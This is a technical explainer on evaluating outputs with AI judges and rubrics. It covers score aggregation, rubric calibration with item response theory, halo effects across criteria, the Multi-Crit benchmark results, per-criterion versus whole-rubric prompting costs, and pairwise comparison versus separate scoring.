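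The final score also depends on whether the lower grade is taken before or after averaging across images. If one image gets 9 for quality and 3 for alignment and another gets 3 and 9, the lower grade is 3 for each image, and the final score is 30. Averaging each criterion across images first would give 6 and 6, and a final score of 60. Liu and colleagues take the lower grade first, which is the right order if every image has to be good in both respects.

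The lowest score also benefits less than the mean from having several criteria. Suppose one caption is equally good on all five criteria, and another is better by 0.4 on each. With the independent errors used above, the better caption gets the higher lowest score about 80% of the time and the higher mean 90% of the time.

### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

A more elaborate method takes the order of the outputs from comparisons and uses the rubric to decide how good they are. Comparisons can separate close outputs, but the winner among eight captions of one photo may be worse than the loser among eight captions of another. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, developed the method for text search, where a judge decides how relevant each document is to a query. It has three steps:

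1. The judge reads ten documents at a time and gives each a relevance score from −5 to +5. A program keeps only the differences between scores and fits a Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every document a strength, such that the probability that one document beats another depends on the difference between their strengths.
2. The judge answers five yes/no questions about each document, from whether it is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth.
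3. A program uses those answers to put the strengths from all queries on one scale.

Step 3 is necessary because Bradley–Terry strengths have no fixed zero. Adding the same number to every document's strength leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a strength of 1.2 on one query can't be compared with a strength on another.

The third step uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of answers. Here the documents are the test takers and the criteria are the questions:

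probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

The difficulty of a criterion is the ability at which a document has a 50% chance of passing it. The discrimination is how steeply that chance rises with ability. This table gives the values that Schmidt and colleagues estimated on one collection of search tasks, and the resulting chances for a document of ability 0:

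| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of passing at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | −2.57 | 1.17 | 95% |
| Contains useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 89% |
| Discusses the particular thing asked about | −0.25 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 30% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 6% |

For each query, the program looks for a positive stretch and a shift that make the strengths predict the judge's yes/no answers:

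ability = stretch × strength + shift

The five difficulties are the same for every query, so a document with an ability of 0.71 always has an even chance of answering the question directly. A document's final score is the average of its five chances, weighted by discrimination. The document in the table scores 0.59.

To test the method, 46 paid annotators graded documents without seeing any scores. Schmidt and colleagues averaged the scores and the human grades for each query. Across queries, the rank correlation between the two averages was 0.538 with the raw strengths and 0.795 after calibration. This is strong evidence that the rubric made scores comparable across queries, though the annotators' questions deliberately resembled the rubric, which probably helped.

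They then used the scores to compare 14 rerankers, models that reorder search results. The standard measure, nDCG, gives most credit for putting relevant documents near the top and normally uses relevance labels from people. The difference in nDCG was statistically significant for 34.1% of the pairs of rerankers with those labels, and for 63.5%, or 1.9 times as many, with the calibrated scores.

Finding more significant differences between rerankers is useful only if those differences favor the better reranker. In 185 comparisons of two rerankers' top results, exactly one of the two versions of nDCG agreed with the annotators. The calibrated version was the one that agreed in 72.4% of these comparisons, against about 53% expected by chance. When its scores for the two rerankers differed by less than 0.02, the calibrated version agreed with the annotators no more often than expected by chance.

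Most of the extra separation came from the rubric. A simpler version that used only the share of criteria passed, without the comparisons, separated about as many pairs of rerankers. The comparisons mainly helped order documents that had passed the same criteria. Three other AI judges preferred the resulting top-ten lists in 81% to 99% of the queries where they had a preference, but those judges may share the original judge's biases.

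All the tests used text, including scanned pages that software had converted to text. Schmidt and colleagues worked at Cohere, which sells two of the 14 rerankers. The full version of the method also needs over 200 judge calls to score the 150 documents for one query.

For captions, the method could show whether a model's captions of one photo are better than its captions of another, but it would not help pick the best of eight captions of the same photo. Multiplying a query's scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes their order, so that order comes entirely from the comparisons.

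The method also assumes that one ability explains all five answers. This is reasonable for relevance, where the criteria range from easy to hard, but a caption can be strong on accuracy and weak on coverage, or the reverse. Schmidt and colleagues suggest a version with several abilities, in which one output beats another only if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Neither caption A nor caption B would win under that rule, so someone would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

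## Whether judges keep the criteria apart

Every rule for combining criterion scores assumes that the accuracy score reflects accuracy and the focus score reflects focus. Chen and colleagues' definition of a rubric says that its criteria should be "mutually independent units". A judge can break this assumption even with a well-written rubric. Suppose a caption of the dog and the kitten is vivid and elegant but wrongly says that the kitten is asleep. A judge might give it a 5 for clarity and, because of the writing, also a 5 for accuracy. This is called halo, the tendency of a general impression to pull all criterion scores in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites studies of halo in human raters from as early as 1920.

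When halo is complete, the judge gives all five criteria the same score, so averaging the scores removes no noise. The scores also mislead anyone using them to find out what went wrong, because the caption with the sleeping kitten gets no low score on any criterion. Milder halo shrinks the differences between the scores, but those differences still carry some information.

### Halo and real correlation

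Correlated scores don't prove halo. Even a perfect judge's scores would be correlated, because a strong captioning model usually writes captions that are accurate, complete and clear, and a weak one often fails at all three. Rao and Callison-Burch report a correlation of 0.94 between the grades for correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a set of text responses graded by people. Much of that correlation is probably real, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful, but some of it may be halo in the graders, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much.

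In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) first compared GPT-3.5's grades with human experts' grades for the same summaries on four criteria, including fluency and relevance. For most pairs of criteria, GPT-3.5's scores were much more strongly correlated than the experts' scores. Its scores on one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores on a different criterion better than their scores on the same one. When it wrote an analysis of fluency, it also commented on other qualities.

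### Edits that should change only one score

Hu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 write 18 edited versions of each. Each edit was meant to damage one quality, for example by adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. The judge then scored the original and edited versions on 11 criteria, one at a time. The two versions should differ only in the damaged quality, so a real correlation between the qualities can't explain a drop in an unrelated score. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect.

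These are the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores, in points, for four of the edits:

| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | No contradiction of the source | No invented content | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Added details that the source doesn't support | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
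| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Contradicting the source lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as it lowered the score for contradictions, even though the edited texts were just as grammatical. Spelling mistakes also affected unrelated scores, but much less than they affected grammar. Unsupported details had little effect on grammar or coherence. The halo effect therefore depends on the fault, and obvious falsehoods seem to cause the largest one. Deleting a sentence caused no halo effect, but only because the judge barely detected the deletion, lowering even the informativeness score by just 0.11.

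GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the intended faults, but its scores on unrelated criteria also moved more. An early version of Prometheus did worst on both counts. All three are old models, so the size of these effects may not apply to current judges.

Better prompts helped little. Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Hu and colleagues also had the judge list the relevant problems before scoring, check its evaluation for considerations unrelated to the criterion, or read the definitions of the other criteria, but none of these helped reliably. Definitions ranging from a bare term to a detailed description produced nearly the same scores, although scores for different criteria were more alike when the definitions were short. Even with the criterion left blank, the judge reacted to grammar and contradictions in much the same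 way, which suggests that it does so by default. Careful wording is worthwhile for other reasons, but it can't be relied on to remove halo.

Withholding information from the judge, as VIEScore does, should work better than instructions. The judge could have found the contradictions only by comparing the text with its source, so it would have missed them if the grammar prompt had left out the source.

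Developers can run the same kind of test on their own judge. They could take 50 good captions, change one fact in each, such as "leaping" to "sleeping", and grade both versions. The accuracy scores should fall and the focus scores should stay the same.

### Criteria that merge in other ways

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well a judge's rubric explains its overall verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto, a text benchmark for ranking chat models. The rubric left more than 90% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall verdicts unexplained. They also found correlations above 0.93 for most criteria.

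The correlations alone are weak evidence of halo, since human grades in HelpSteer2 are just as strongly correlated. The unexplained verdicts are more worrying. Halo can't fully explain them, because if one impression had determined both the criterion scores and the verdict, the scores would have predicted the verdict well. This judge's verdicts must have depended largely on something outside the rubric, or on noise. A developer could not use its criterion scores to explain why one model ranked above another.

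A judge can also grade on one criterion and ignore another, which is different from grading on a general impression of the whole answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested 26 text judges on Thai bar exam essays, using a rubric that covered both the final answer and the legal reasoning. One weak judge put essays with the right answer in the upper band no matter how poor the reasoning was. Another graded essays on whether they cited the decisive law and ignored whether the answer was right.

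### How Multi-Crit tests multimodal judges

*Multi-Crit* tests whether multimodal judges can prefer one of two answers on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. It has 425 prompts, each with an image and two answers, and 1,425 human preferences, each on a single criterion. People preferred different answers on different criteria for 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts and 109 of the 126 reasoning problems. On these prompts, a judge that picks the same answer on every criterion gets at least one criterion wrong.

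Nine doctoral students in computer science made the comparisons, one criterion at a time. Three of them judged each item, and the researchers kept a preference only if all three agreed or if two agreed and the third called a tie. Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.72 on open-ended prompts and 0.81 on reasoning problems.

The researchers then tested 25 judges with a separate call for each criterion. Each call included the image, the question, both answers and one criterion. Besides average accuracy per criterion, they report three measures, given here in plainer terms than the paper's:

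- All criteria right is the share of prompts on which the judge agrees with people on every criterion.
- Trade-off noticed covers only prompts where people's preferences conflict. It is the share of these on which the judge also picks different answers for at least one of the conflicting pairs of criteria, even if it gets them the wrong way round.
- Conflict resolved is the share of all conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both criteria right.

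For the comic panel described earlier, people preferred answer A on completeness, B on grounding and A on factuality. That makes two conflicts, one between completeness and grounding and one between grounding and factuality. Four judges might score as follows:

| Picks on completeness, grounding, factuality | Criteria right | All criteria right | Trade-off noticed | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
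| A, B, A | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A, B, B | 2 of 3 | No | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| A, A, A | 2 of 3 | No | No | 0 of 2 |
| B, A, B | 0 of 3 | No | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The judge in the last row is wrong on every criterion but still gets credit for noticing the trade-off. A judge that flips a coin for each criterion would often earn it too, because it misses the trade-off only when all its picks are the same. It would get credit for 50% of trade-offs with two criteria, 75% with three and 87.5% with four, and would resolve 25% of conflicts.

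### What the 25 judges did

The table gives results on the open-ended prompts for seven of the judges, with coin flipping on three criteria for comparison:

| Judge | Average per criterion | All criteria right | Trade-off noticed | Conflict resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 32.8% | 64.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 31.4% | 66.0% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 29.8% | 62.6% | 38.5% |
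| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 28.8% | 66.5% | 37.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1% | 30.4% | 64.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 9.4% | 36.1% | 17.3% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 8.4% |
| Coin flipping | 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 25% |

The best judge, o4-mini, got every criterion right on 32.78% of the prompts. Its average accuracy of 69.67% per criterion mostly explains this result. The prompts have about 3.3 criteria each, so a judge with that accuracy and independent errors would get all of them right about 30% of the time (0.6967^3.3).

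This measure is also a poor test of halo. People preferred the same answer on every criterion for 93 of the 299 prompts. A judge with complete halo would prefer one answer on every criterion for every prompt. If it always picked the right answer on those 93, it would get 31% of all prompts entirely right, which is more than GPT-5 did.

The trade-off measure is more revealing. Suppose a prompt has three criteria, people prefer A on two and B on one, and a judge is right 70% of the time on each criterion independently. It picks the same answer on all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it detects the trade-off 79% of the time. A judge that was right only half the time would still detect it 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 25 judges on this measure, detected 66.5% of trade-offs. The exact comparison depends on the number of criteria per prompt,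 but the judges seem to have picked the same answer on every criterion too often, which is what halo would cause. This happened even though each criterion was judged in a separate call that didn't include the other verdicts.

For the strongest judges, the halo was far from complete. o4-mini resolved 43.1% of the conflicts. It would have resolved about 49% (0.6967 squared) if its errors had been independent, and none if the halo had been complete. UnifiedReward was much closer to complete halo, picking the same answer on every criterion in 83.5% of the prompts with a conflict.

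On reasoning problems, o4-mini showed little sign of a halo effect. It averaged 80.9% accuracy per criterion and resolved 65.8% of the conflicts, almost exactly what we would expect if its errors on different criteria were independent. However, some of these conflicts may be easy to resolve. When exploration conflicts with efficiency, a judge can get both right just by seeing which answer is longer.

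Some of the errors were random. When the researchers ran o4-mini several times and took a majority vote on each criterion, the share of open-ended prompts on which it judged every criterion correctly rose from 32.8% to 37.1%. GPT-4o made similar gains, but other judges didn't improve consistently.

The benchmark also gives some evidence that reasoning helps a small judge keep criteria apart. When a prompt switched on InternVL3.5-8B's thinking mode, the model detected 62.1% of the trade-offs in open-ended prompts, up from 44.7%, and resolved 32.3% of the conflicts, up from 25.0%. Its average accuracy rose by only two points, so thinking seems to have reduced halo more than it improved individual verdicts. The 38-billion-parameter version hardly changed with thinking on.

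These results come from deliberately difficult pairs. The researchers removed most pairs with very different lengths and, among the reasoning problems, pairs in which only one answer was correct. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared the remaining answers on overall quality, and the researchers discarded every pair on which all three agreed. This last step mainly left pairs with conflicting preferences. Judges would probably be more accurate on everyday outputs.

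Those three models were also among the 25 judges tested. The filter removed pairs that were easy for all three, which may have lowered their scores compared with the others'. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little. All 25 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

### Judges trained on overall preferences

Four of the 25 judges had extra training to grade or compare answers. Three of them, R1-Reward, LLaVA-Critic-R1 and UnifiedReward, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their results show what the training changed. The table gives accuracy on four criteria and the share of open-ended trade-offs noticed:

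| Judge | Grounding, open-ended | Grounding, reasoning | Expressiveness, open-ended | Efficiency, reasoning | Trade-off noticed, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before judge training | 51.7% | 46.9% | 64.1% | 65.1% | 36.1% |
| R1-Reward | 60.7% | 58.0% | 55.4% | 60.6% | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 57.6% | 53.1% | 63.7% | 55.1% | 39.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 52.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% | 54.1% | 16.5% |

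All three improved on visual grounding but got worse on expressiveness and efficiency. UnifiedReward's grounding gain on open-ended prompts was only half a point. LLaVA-Critic, which started from a different model, gained 2.5 points on grounding in reasoning problems and lost 1.5 on open-ended prompts.

The researchers attribute this pattern to training on overall preferences with only a few kinds of prompt. An overall preference records only which of two answers is better. If the better answer usually describes the image more faithfully, training can reward a judge for checking answers against the image. But it never rewards the judge for preferring one answer on accuracy and the other on style, because the training data contain no such labels.

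The training didn't always increase halo, though. R1-Reward and LLaVA-Critic-R1 detected somewhat more trade-offs in open-ended tasks than the original model did, and only UnifiedReward detected far fewer. UnifiedReward also improved on a criterion other than grounding, as its accuracy on logic in reasoning problems rose from 52.3% to 70.9%.

Labels for separate criteria are an obvious remedy. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B on yes/no questions about generated images, with separate human labels for naturalness, technical quality and rationality. The training data also included labels for how well images match their prompts and for safety. The judge reasoned first and earned a reward for each correct answer. Wu and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on good and bad images, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

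| Criterion | Before training | Trained on this criterion only | Trained on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 68.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Technical quality | 63.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Rationality | 64.8 | 82.7 | 81.6 |

One judge trained on everything did about as well as three specialists, so learning several criteria together didn't noticeably make it confuse them. The labels also seem to differ enough between criteria to teach the distinction. The three test sets have 605 images each, and people labeled 300 negative for naturalness but only 158 negative for technical quality. If these are the same images, as the equal sizes suggest, at least 142 have different labels on the two criteria. A judge that always gave an image the same label on both would get one of the two wrong on each of those images.

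Wu and colleagues measured each criterion separately. Their results show better accuracy per criterion, but not how often the judge gave the same image different verdicts on different criteria when people did.

### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

In its main test, Multi-Crit used a separate call for each criterion. The researchers also gave four judges all the criteria for a prompt in one call, with an instruction to analyze each independently:

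| Judge | Trade-off noticed, open-ended: separate → one call | Conflict resolved, open-ended: separate → one call | Conflict resolved, reasoning: separate → one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0% → 38.8% | 44.9% → 26.4% | 55.2% → 34.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% → 60.7% | 38.5% → 43.5% | 56.6% → 61.6% |
| o4-mini | 64.6% → 58.7% | 43.1% → 40.1% | 65.8% → 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% → 62.6% | 37.9% → 41.1% | 52.3% → 40.2% |

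When a single call graded all the criteria, GPT-4o became much worse at keeping them apart. GPT-5 resolved more conflicts, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little on open-ended prompts and got clearly worse on reasoning problems. All four models noticed fewer trade-offs on open-ended prompts. This is to be expected, because each new verdict depends on the ones already written.

In one of the benchmark's examples, a fault on one criterion affected the judge's verdict on another. A user asks for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket, along with a description of his hair. One answer gives "30s" but adds that he wears period attire, which the photo doesn't support. The other gives "late 30s to early 40s" and invents nothing. People preferred the first answer on completeness and the second on factuality, and o4-mini agreed when it judged each criterion in a separate call. When it judged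 the criteria together in a single call, it marked the second answer down on completeness for covering two decades. It then marked that answer down on factuality for the same reason, and overlooked the period attire.

Judging all the criteria in a single call can still raise the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right. On open-ended prompts, it did so by 3 to 5 points for GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't mean that the judges kept the criteria apart better, because more uniform verdicts help on prompts where people prefer the same answer on every criterion. An audit of essay grading, covered in a later section, found that separate calls cut halo roughly in half.

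Grading each criterion in a separate call costs more than grading the whole rubric in one call, but the cost rises by less than the number of calls does. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly compare language-model judges with cheaper classifiers, but they also ran three inexpensive text judges both ways. The judges gave 5,003 criterion grades on essays, dialogues, chatbot answers and other texts, which took 5,003 separate calls or 1,021 calls with the whole rubric.

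| Judge | Separate calls | Whole rubric | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.2 |

Grading each criterion separately took nearly five times as many calls but cost at most 1.8 times as much, mainly because most of the cost is for the judge's output, and the judge has to reason about every criterion and explain its verdict either way. Whole-rubric prompts are also longer, and some providers charge less for the fixed instructions that separate calls repeat. DeepSeek's low ratio is partly due to the mix of companies that hosted the model. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been about 1.6.

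Accuracy was similar too. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods for each judge on nine sets of texts, for 27 comparisons in all. In 16 of them, the difference was reliably within five points. Only four showed a clear difference, two in each direction. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two favoring the whole rubric remained significant. Both were on essays by English learners, where using the whole rubric raised exact agreement with human grades by about six points for Luna and Gemini.

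The essay result may have little to do with separating criteria. On a five-level scale, Luna's grades averaged 1.28 levels below the human grades with separate calls and 1.05 below with the whole rubric. Its agreement rose on some traits, such as syntax (from 13.2% to 30.6%), and fell on others, such as cohesion (from 44.6% to 32.6%). This could have happened because the grades moved closer together, or because Luna became more lenient on some traits.

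Average accuracy can't show whether grading the criteria in one call increases halo. When human grades on two criteria are nearly always the same, as in HelpSteer2, a judge can copy its grade on one criterion to the other and lose almost no accuracy. Copying causes errors on outputs that are strong on one criterion and weak on the other, which Multi-Crit selects on purpose and ordinary test sets may rarely include.

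With images, separate calls could cost relatively more than in these text tests, because each call sends the image again. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if a recent call began the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts gave the criterion before the text to be graded, so nearly every repeat of that text in Luna's calls was billed at full price. A developer can limit the extra cost by putting the image, the question and the output first and the criterion last, so that all the calls for one caption share a long opening.

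Grading accuracy in one call and coverage and focus together in another would cost even less. Accuracy could have its own call because a false description does the most harm and the halo effect can hide it.

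## Tests of rubrics against overall scores and pairwise comparison

The most direct test of whether separate criteria help is to grade the same outputs in several ways and see which grades agree best with human judgments. Researchers have rarely done this with outputs that are close in quality, and most similar tests use text.

### Three ways of grading 15 kinds of task

*Judge Anything* has the widest comparison for multimodal judges. Pu and colleagues collected 1,500 prompts covering 15 combinations of input and output, such as describing a video or making a sound to fit a picture. Four models responded to each prompt, and five judges graded the responses in three ways:

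- **Overall:** the judge reasoned about the response and gave one grade.
- **Rubric:** the judge first assessed six fixed criteria (relevance, trustworthiness, creativity, clarity, coherence and completeness), then gave an overall grade.
- **Checklist:** the judge first worked through items written for that prompt, about 19 on average, then gave an overall grade.

The judges scored single responses from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs, with ties allowed. The two responses in each pair came from different models and were not chosen for similar quality, so this is not a test of responses that are close in quality.

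Five of the 15 combinations are understanding tasks, where the response is text. The table shows how well the judges' 1–5 scores correlated with people's on these tasks:

| Judge | Overall | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.576 | 0.623 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.456 | 0.565 | 0.745 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 0.415 | 0.552 | 0.646 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.423 | 0.491 | 0.554 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.429 | 0.492 | 0.551 |

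All five judges, though old models now, improved with the rubric and again with the checklist. The size of Gemini-1.5-Pro's gain from the checklist is harder to trust, because it drafted the checklists before people selected the items. Its correlation rose by 0.18, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for the other judges. The annotators also marked the checklist items, which may have drawn people and judges to the same points.

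In pairwise comparisons on the same tasks, the rubric raised Gemini-1.5-Pro's agreement with people from 60.5% to 69.4% of pairs but lowered Gemini-2.0-Flash's from 58.1% to 47.8%.

### When the rubric made a judge worse

The other ten combinations are generation tasks, where the response is an image, a video or a sound. On these, GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy fell from 52.55% with an overall verdict to 32.27% with the rubric and 30.27% with the checklist. The accuracy of Gemini-1.5-Pro and LearnLM hardly changed.

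GPT-4o's drop in accuracy came mostly from a few kinds of task. The rubric cut its accuracy from 78% to 3% on edited videos and from 52.5% to 17.3% on images generated from text. On edited images, its accuracy rose from 49% to 69%. Random guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would be right about a third of the time, so 3% suggests a systematic fault, such as giving nearly every pair the same answer.

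Pu and colleagues' explanation fits this. With the rubric, GPT-4o chose one of the three options far more often than the others. In one example, it also invented content that was in neither response and confused the user's input with the models' output.

They also blame criteria that don't suit the task, such as "coherence" for a soundtrack. When two responses were about equal on such a criterion, people chose the one they preferred overall, while judges tended to declare a tie. Extra ties can't fully explain GPT-4o's drop, though, because its accuracy with ties excluded also fell, from 69.8% to 53.0%, which is close to chance.

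A checklist item can mislead a judge too. For a prompt that asked for an image of a gun, the checklist included an item on whether the picture was free of harmful content. Gemini-1.5-Pro treated the gun itself as harmful and gave the picture a low score for trustworthiness. The item needed to define what would count as harmful in a picture that was supposed to show a gun.

### Answers that differ by a single error

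The clearest test with close outputs comes from medicine and uses only text. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, took good answers to 254 medical queries and had GPT-4.1 make a copy of each with exactly one clinically important error. For instance, the copy might leave out a warning sign or make the problem sound less urgent. GPT-4.1 then judged both versions, three times in each order, with one of three rubrics or with none:

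| Rubric | Correct answer preferred | Tie | Flawed answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Same general criteria for every query | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% |
| Written for the query by GPT-4o | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Written for the query from medical sources | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |

The best rubrics doubled the share of correct preferences without adding reversals. Finer scales reduced ties but increased reversals in Girrbach and colleagues' tests. The judge still missed the error in more than 60% of pairs.

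That can happen because a program adds up the weights of the yes/no criteria that an answer satisfies, so two answers tie whenever no criterion covers the detail that changed. Chen and colleagues checked the rubrics against the requirements in physicians' rubrics for the same queries. The rubrics based on medical sources covered 50.2% of those requirements, GPT-4o's covered 40.8%, and the general criteria covered 4.2%. The general criteria still brought nearly half of the total improvement, so coverage isn't the only thing that matters. They may have made the judge read more carefully.

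The system that wrote the best rubrics searched medical websites, split the evidence into single facts, worked out what the user needed, drafted criteria, and then looked for gaps. This took about six model calls and 43 seconds per query. Rubrics that the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote directly from the query covered only 6.3% of the physicians' requirements.

Chen and colleagues also report that the average score gap between the two versions grew from 0.8 points without a rubric to 8.7 with the best one. That figure is less informative, because the weights on the criteria determine how large the gap can be. GPT-4.1 both planted the errors and judged the answers, so its own errors may be easier or harder for it to detect than those that models make by accident.

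### What part of the rubric helps

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubric to see which ones mattered. Six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the same six graded all the answers. The judges saw any figures in the questions as images, but all the answers were text. For drawing questions, the models described their drawings in words.

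For 12 of the questions, the judges graded again with less guidance. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from differences between judges:

| Guidance | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria, score levels and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Without that answer, they disagreed more and gave scores higher by 7.4% of full marks.

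With the full rubric, the judges clearly separated the answers to five of the questions. Without any guidance, they separated the answers about as well on a mathematics question and a civics question, presumably because they could solve those questions themselves. On the other three, the spread between answers shrank to 30–36% of its size with the full rubric.

A checklist written for one photo can give the judge the same kind of information as an official answer, which captions don't have. This could be why checklists did better than fixed criteria in Pu and colleagues' test, and why rubrics written from medical sources did better than general ones.

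Essays are closer to open-ended outputs, and there the rubric didn't help. The six writers' essay scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, whether the judges used a 26-level scale or had no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from better prose. Lin had no human grades to settle this, so the reliability figures also measure only how well the judges agreed with each other, not whether they were right.

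*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four US law exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the exam, when the prompt included the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt. Asking for a separate score on each part of the rubric did no better than asking for a single grade with the rubric in the prompt.

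So the rubric helped there, but splitting the grade into separate scores didn't. The students' answers probably varied widely in quality, and the result might be different for outputs of similar quality, where one overall grade has too few levels to separate them. Students can also use separate scores to see what to work on, a benefit that correlation with the professor's grade doesn't measure.

### Choosing the best of several responses

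Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested a use of rubrics that depends on telling similar outputs apart. A model wrote 4 to 40 responses to a medical or science question, a judge graded each one on yes/no criteria written for that question, and a program kept the response with the highest total. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the selected response.

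The chosen response scored higher than a single response in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four responses to choose from and 17.2 points with 40. The average quality of the responses stayed about the same, so the gain came from choosing among them.

These gains don't show that a rubric is better than an overall score, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for responses chosen without a rubric. Their final grades were also based on rubrics, which would favor responses chosen with a rubric. All the responses to a question came from the same model, so many were probably similar, but the researchers didn't check how similar they were.

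They also used the judges to train small models. The training method compares eight responses to each question and uses only the differences in their scores, so ties waste data. If six of the eight score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are ties.

Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced ties in all eight training settings. The resulting models did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of the eight where GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet the same judge was less accurate on the finer scale, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. So a score that separates more responses can be more useful in training even if it is wrong more often.

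Grading all the criteria in one call instead of separately increased ties in seven of eight settings and lowered accuracy in seven of eight. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. When the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, the trained models did best in 12 of 16 comparisons with the other two formats. If a weak judge explains first, its explanation may mislead it.

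### The case for pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison may separate close outputs better than any of these scoring methods. For generated images and videos, the evidence in *GenArena* is strong. Li and colleagues ran four judges in both formats on sets of pairs with known human preferences. Comparing the two outputs side by side was more accurate than scoring them separately in 16 of 17 tests. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B:

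| Task | Separate scores | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Edited images, GenAI-Bench | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| Edited images, EditScore-Bench | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Generated videos, GenAI-Bench | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Generated videos, VideoGen-RewardBench | 57.0% | 61.5% |

The exception was UnifiedReward, a judge with extra training, which fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench. Another small judge, GLM 4.6V Flash, reached 87.2% on that set with side-by-side comparison, while GPT-5 reached 75.5% with separate scores. This shows how much the format matters, but not that the small model is a better judge than GPT-5, since Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with side-by-side comparison.

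The order of the outputs was also more consistent. On EditScore-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs rose from 0.58 to 0.71.

To rank image models, Li and colleagues turn many comparisons into Elo ratings, which give the chance that model i beats model j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

On basic editing, GPT Image 1.5 has the highest rating, 1162, and the next model has 1065. This gap implies that GPT Image 1.5 would win 64% of comparisons between the two.

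On one set of editing prompts, an Elo ranking of seven models from pairwise comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. A ranking from separate scores had a correlation of 0.36. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the format and may overstate it, because the separate scores came from GPT-4.1 and partly from other papers, while the comparisons came from Qwen3-VL 8B. Seven models is also a small sample for a correlation.

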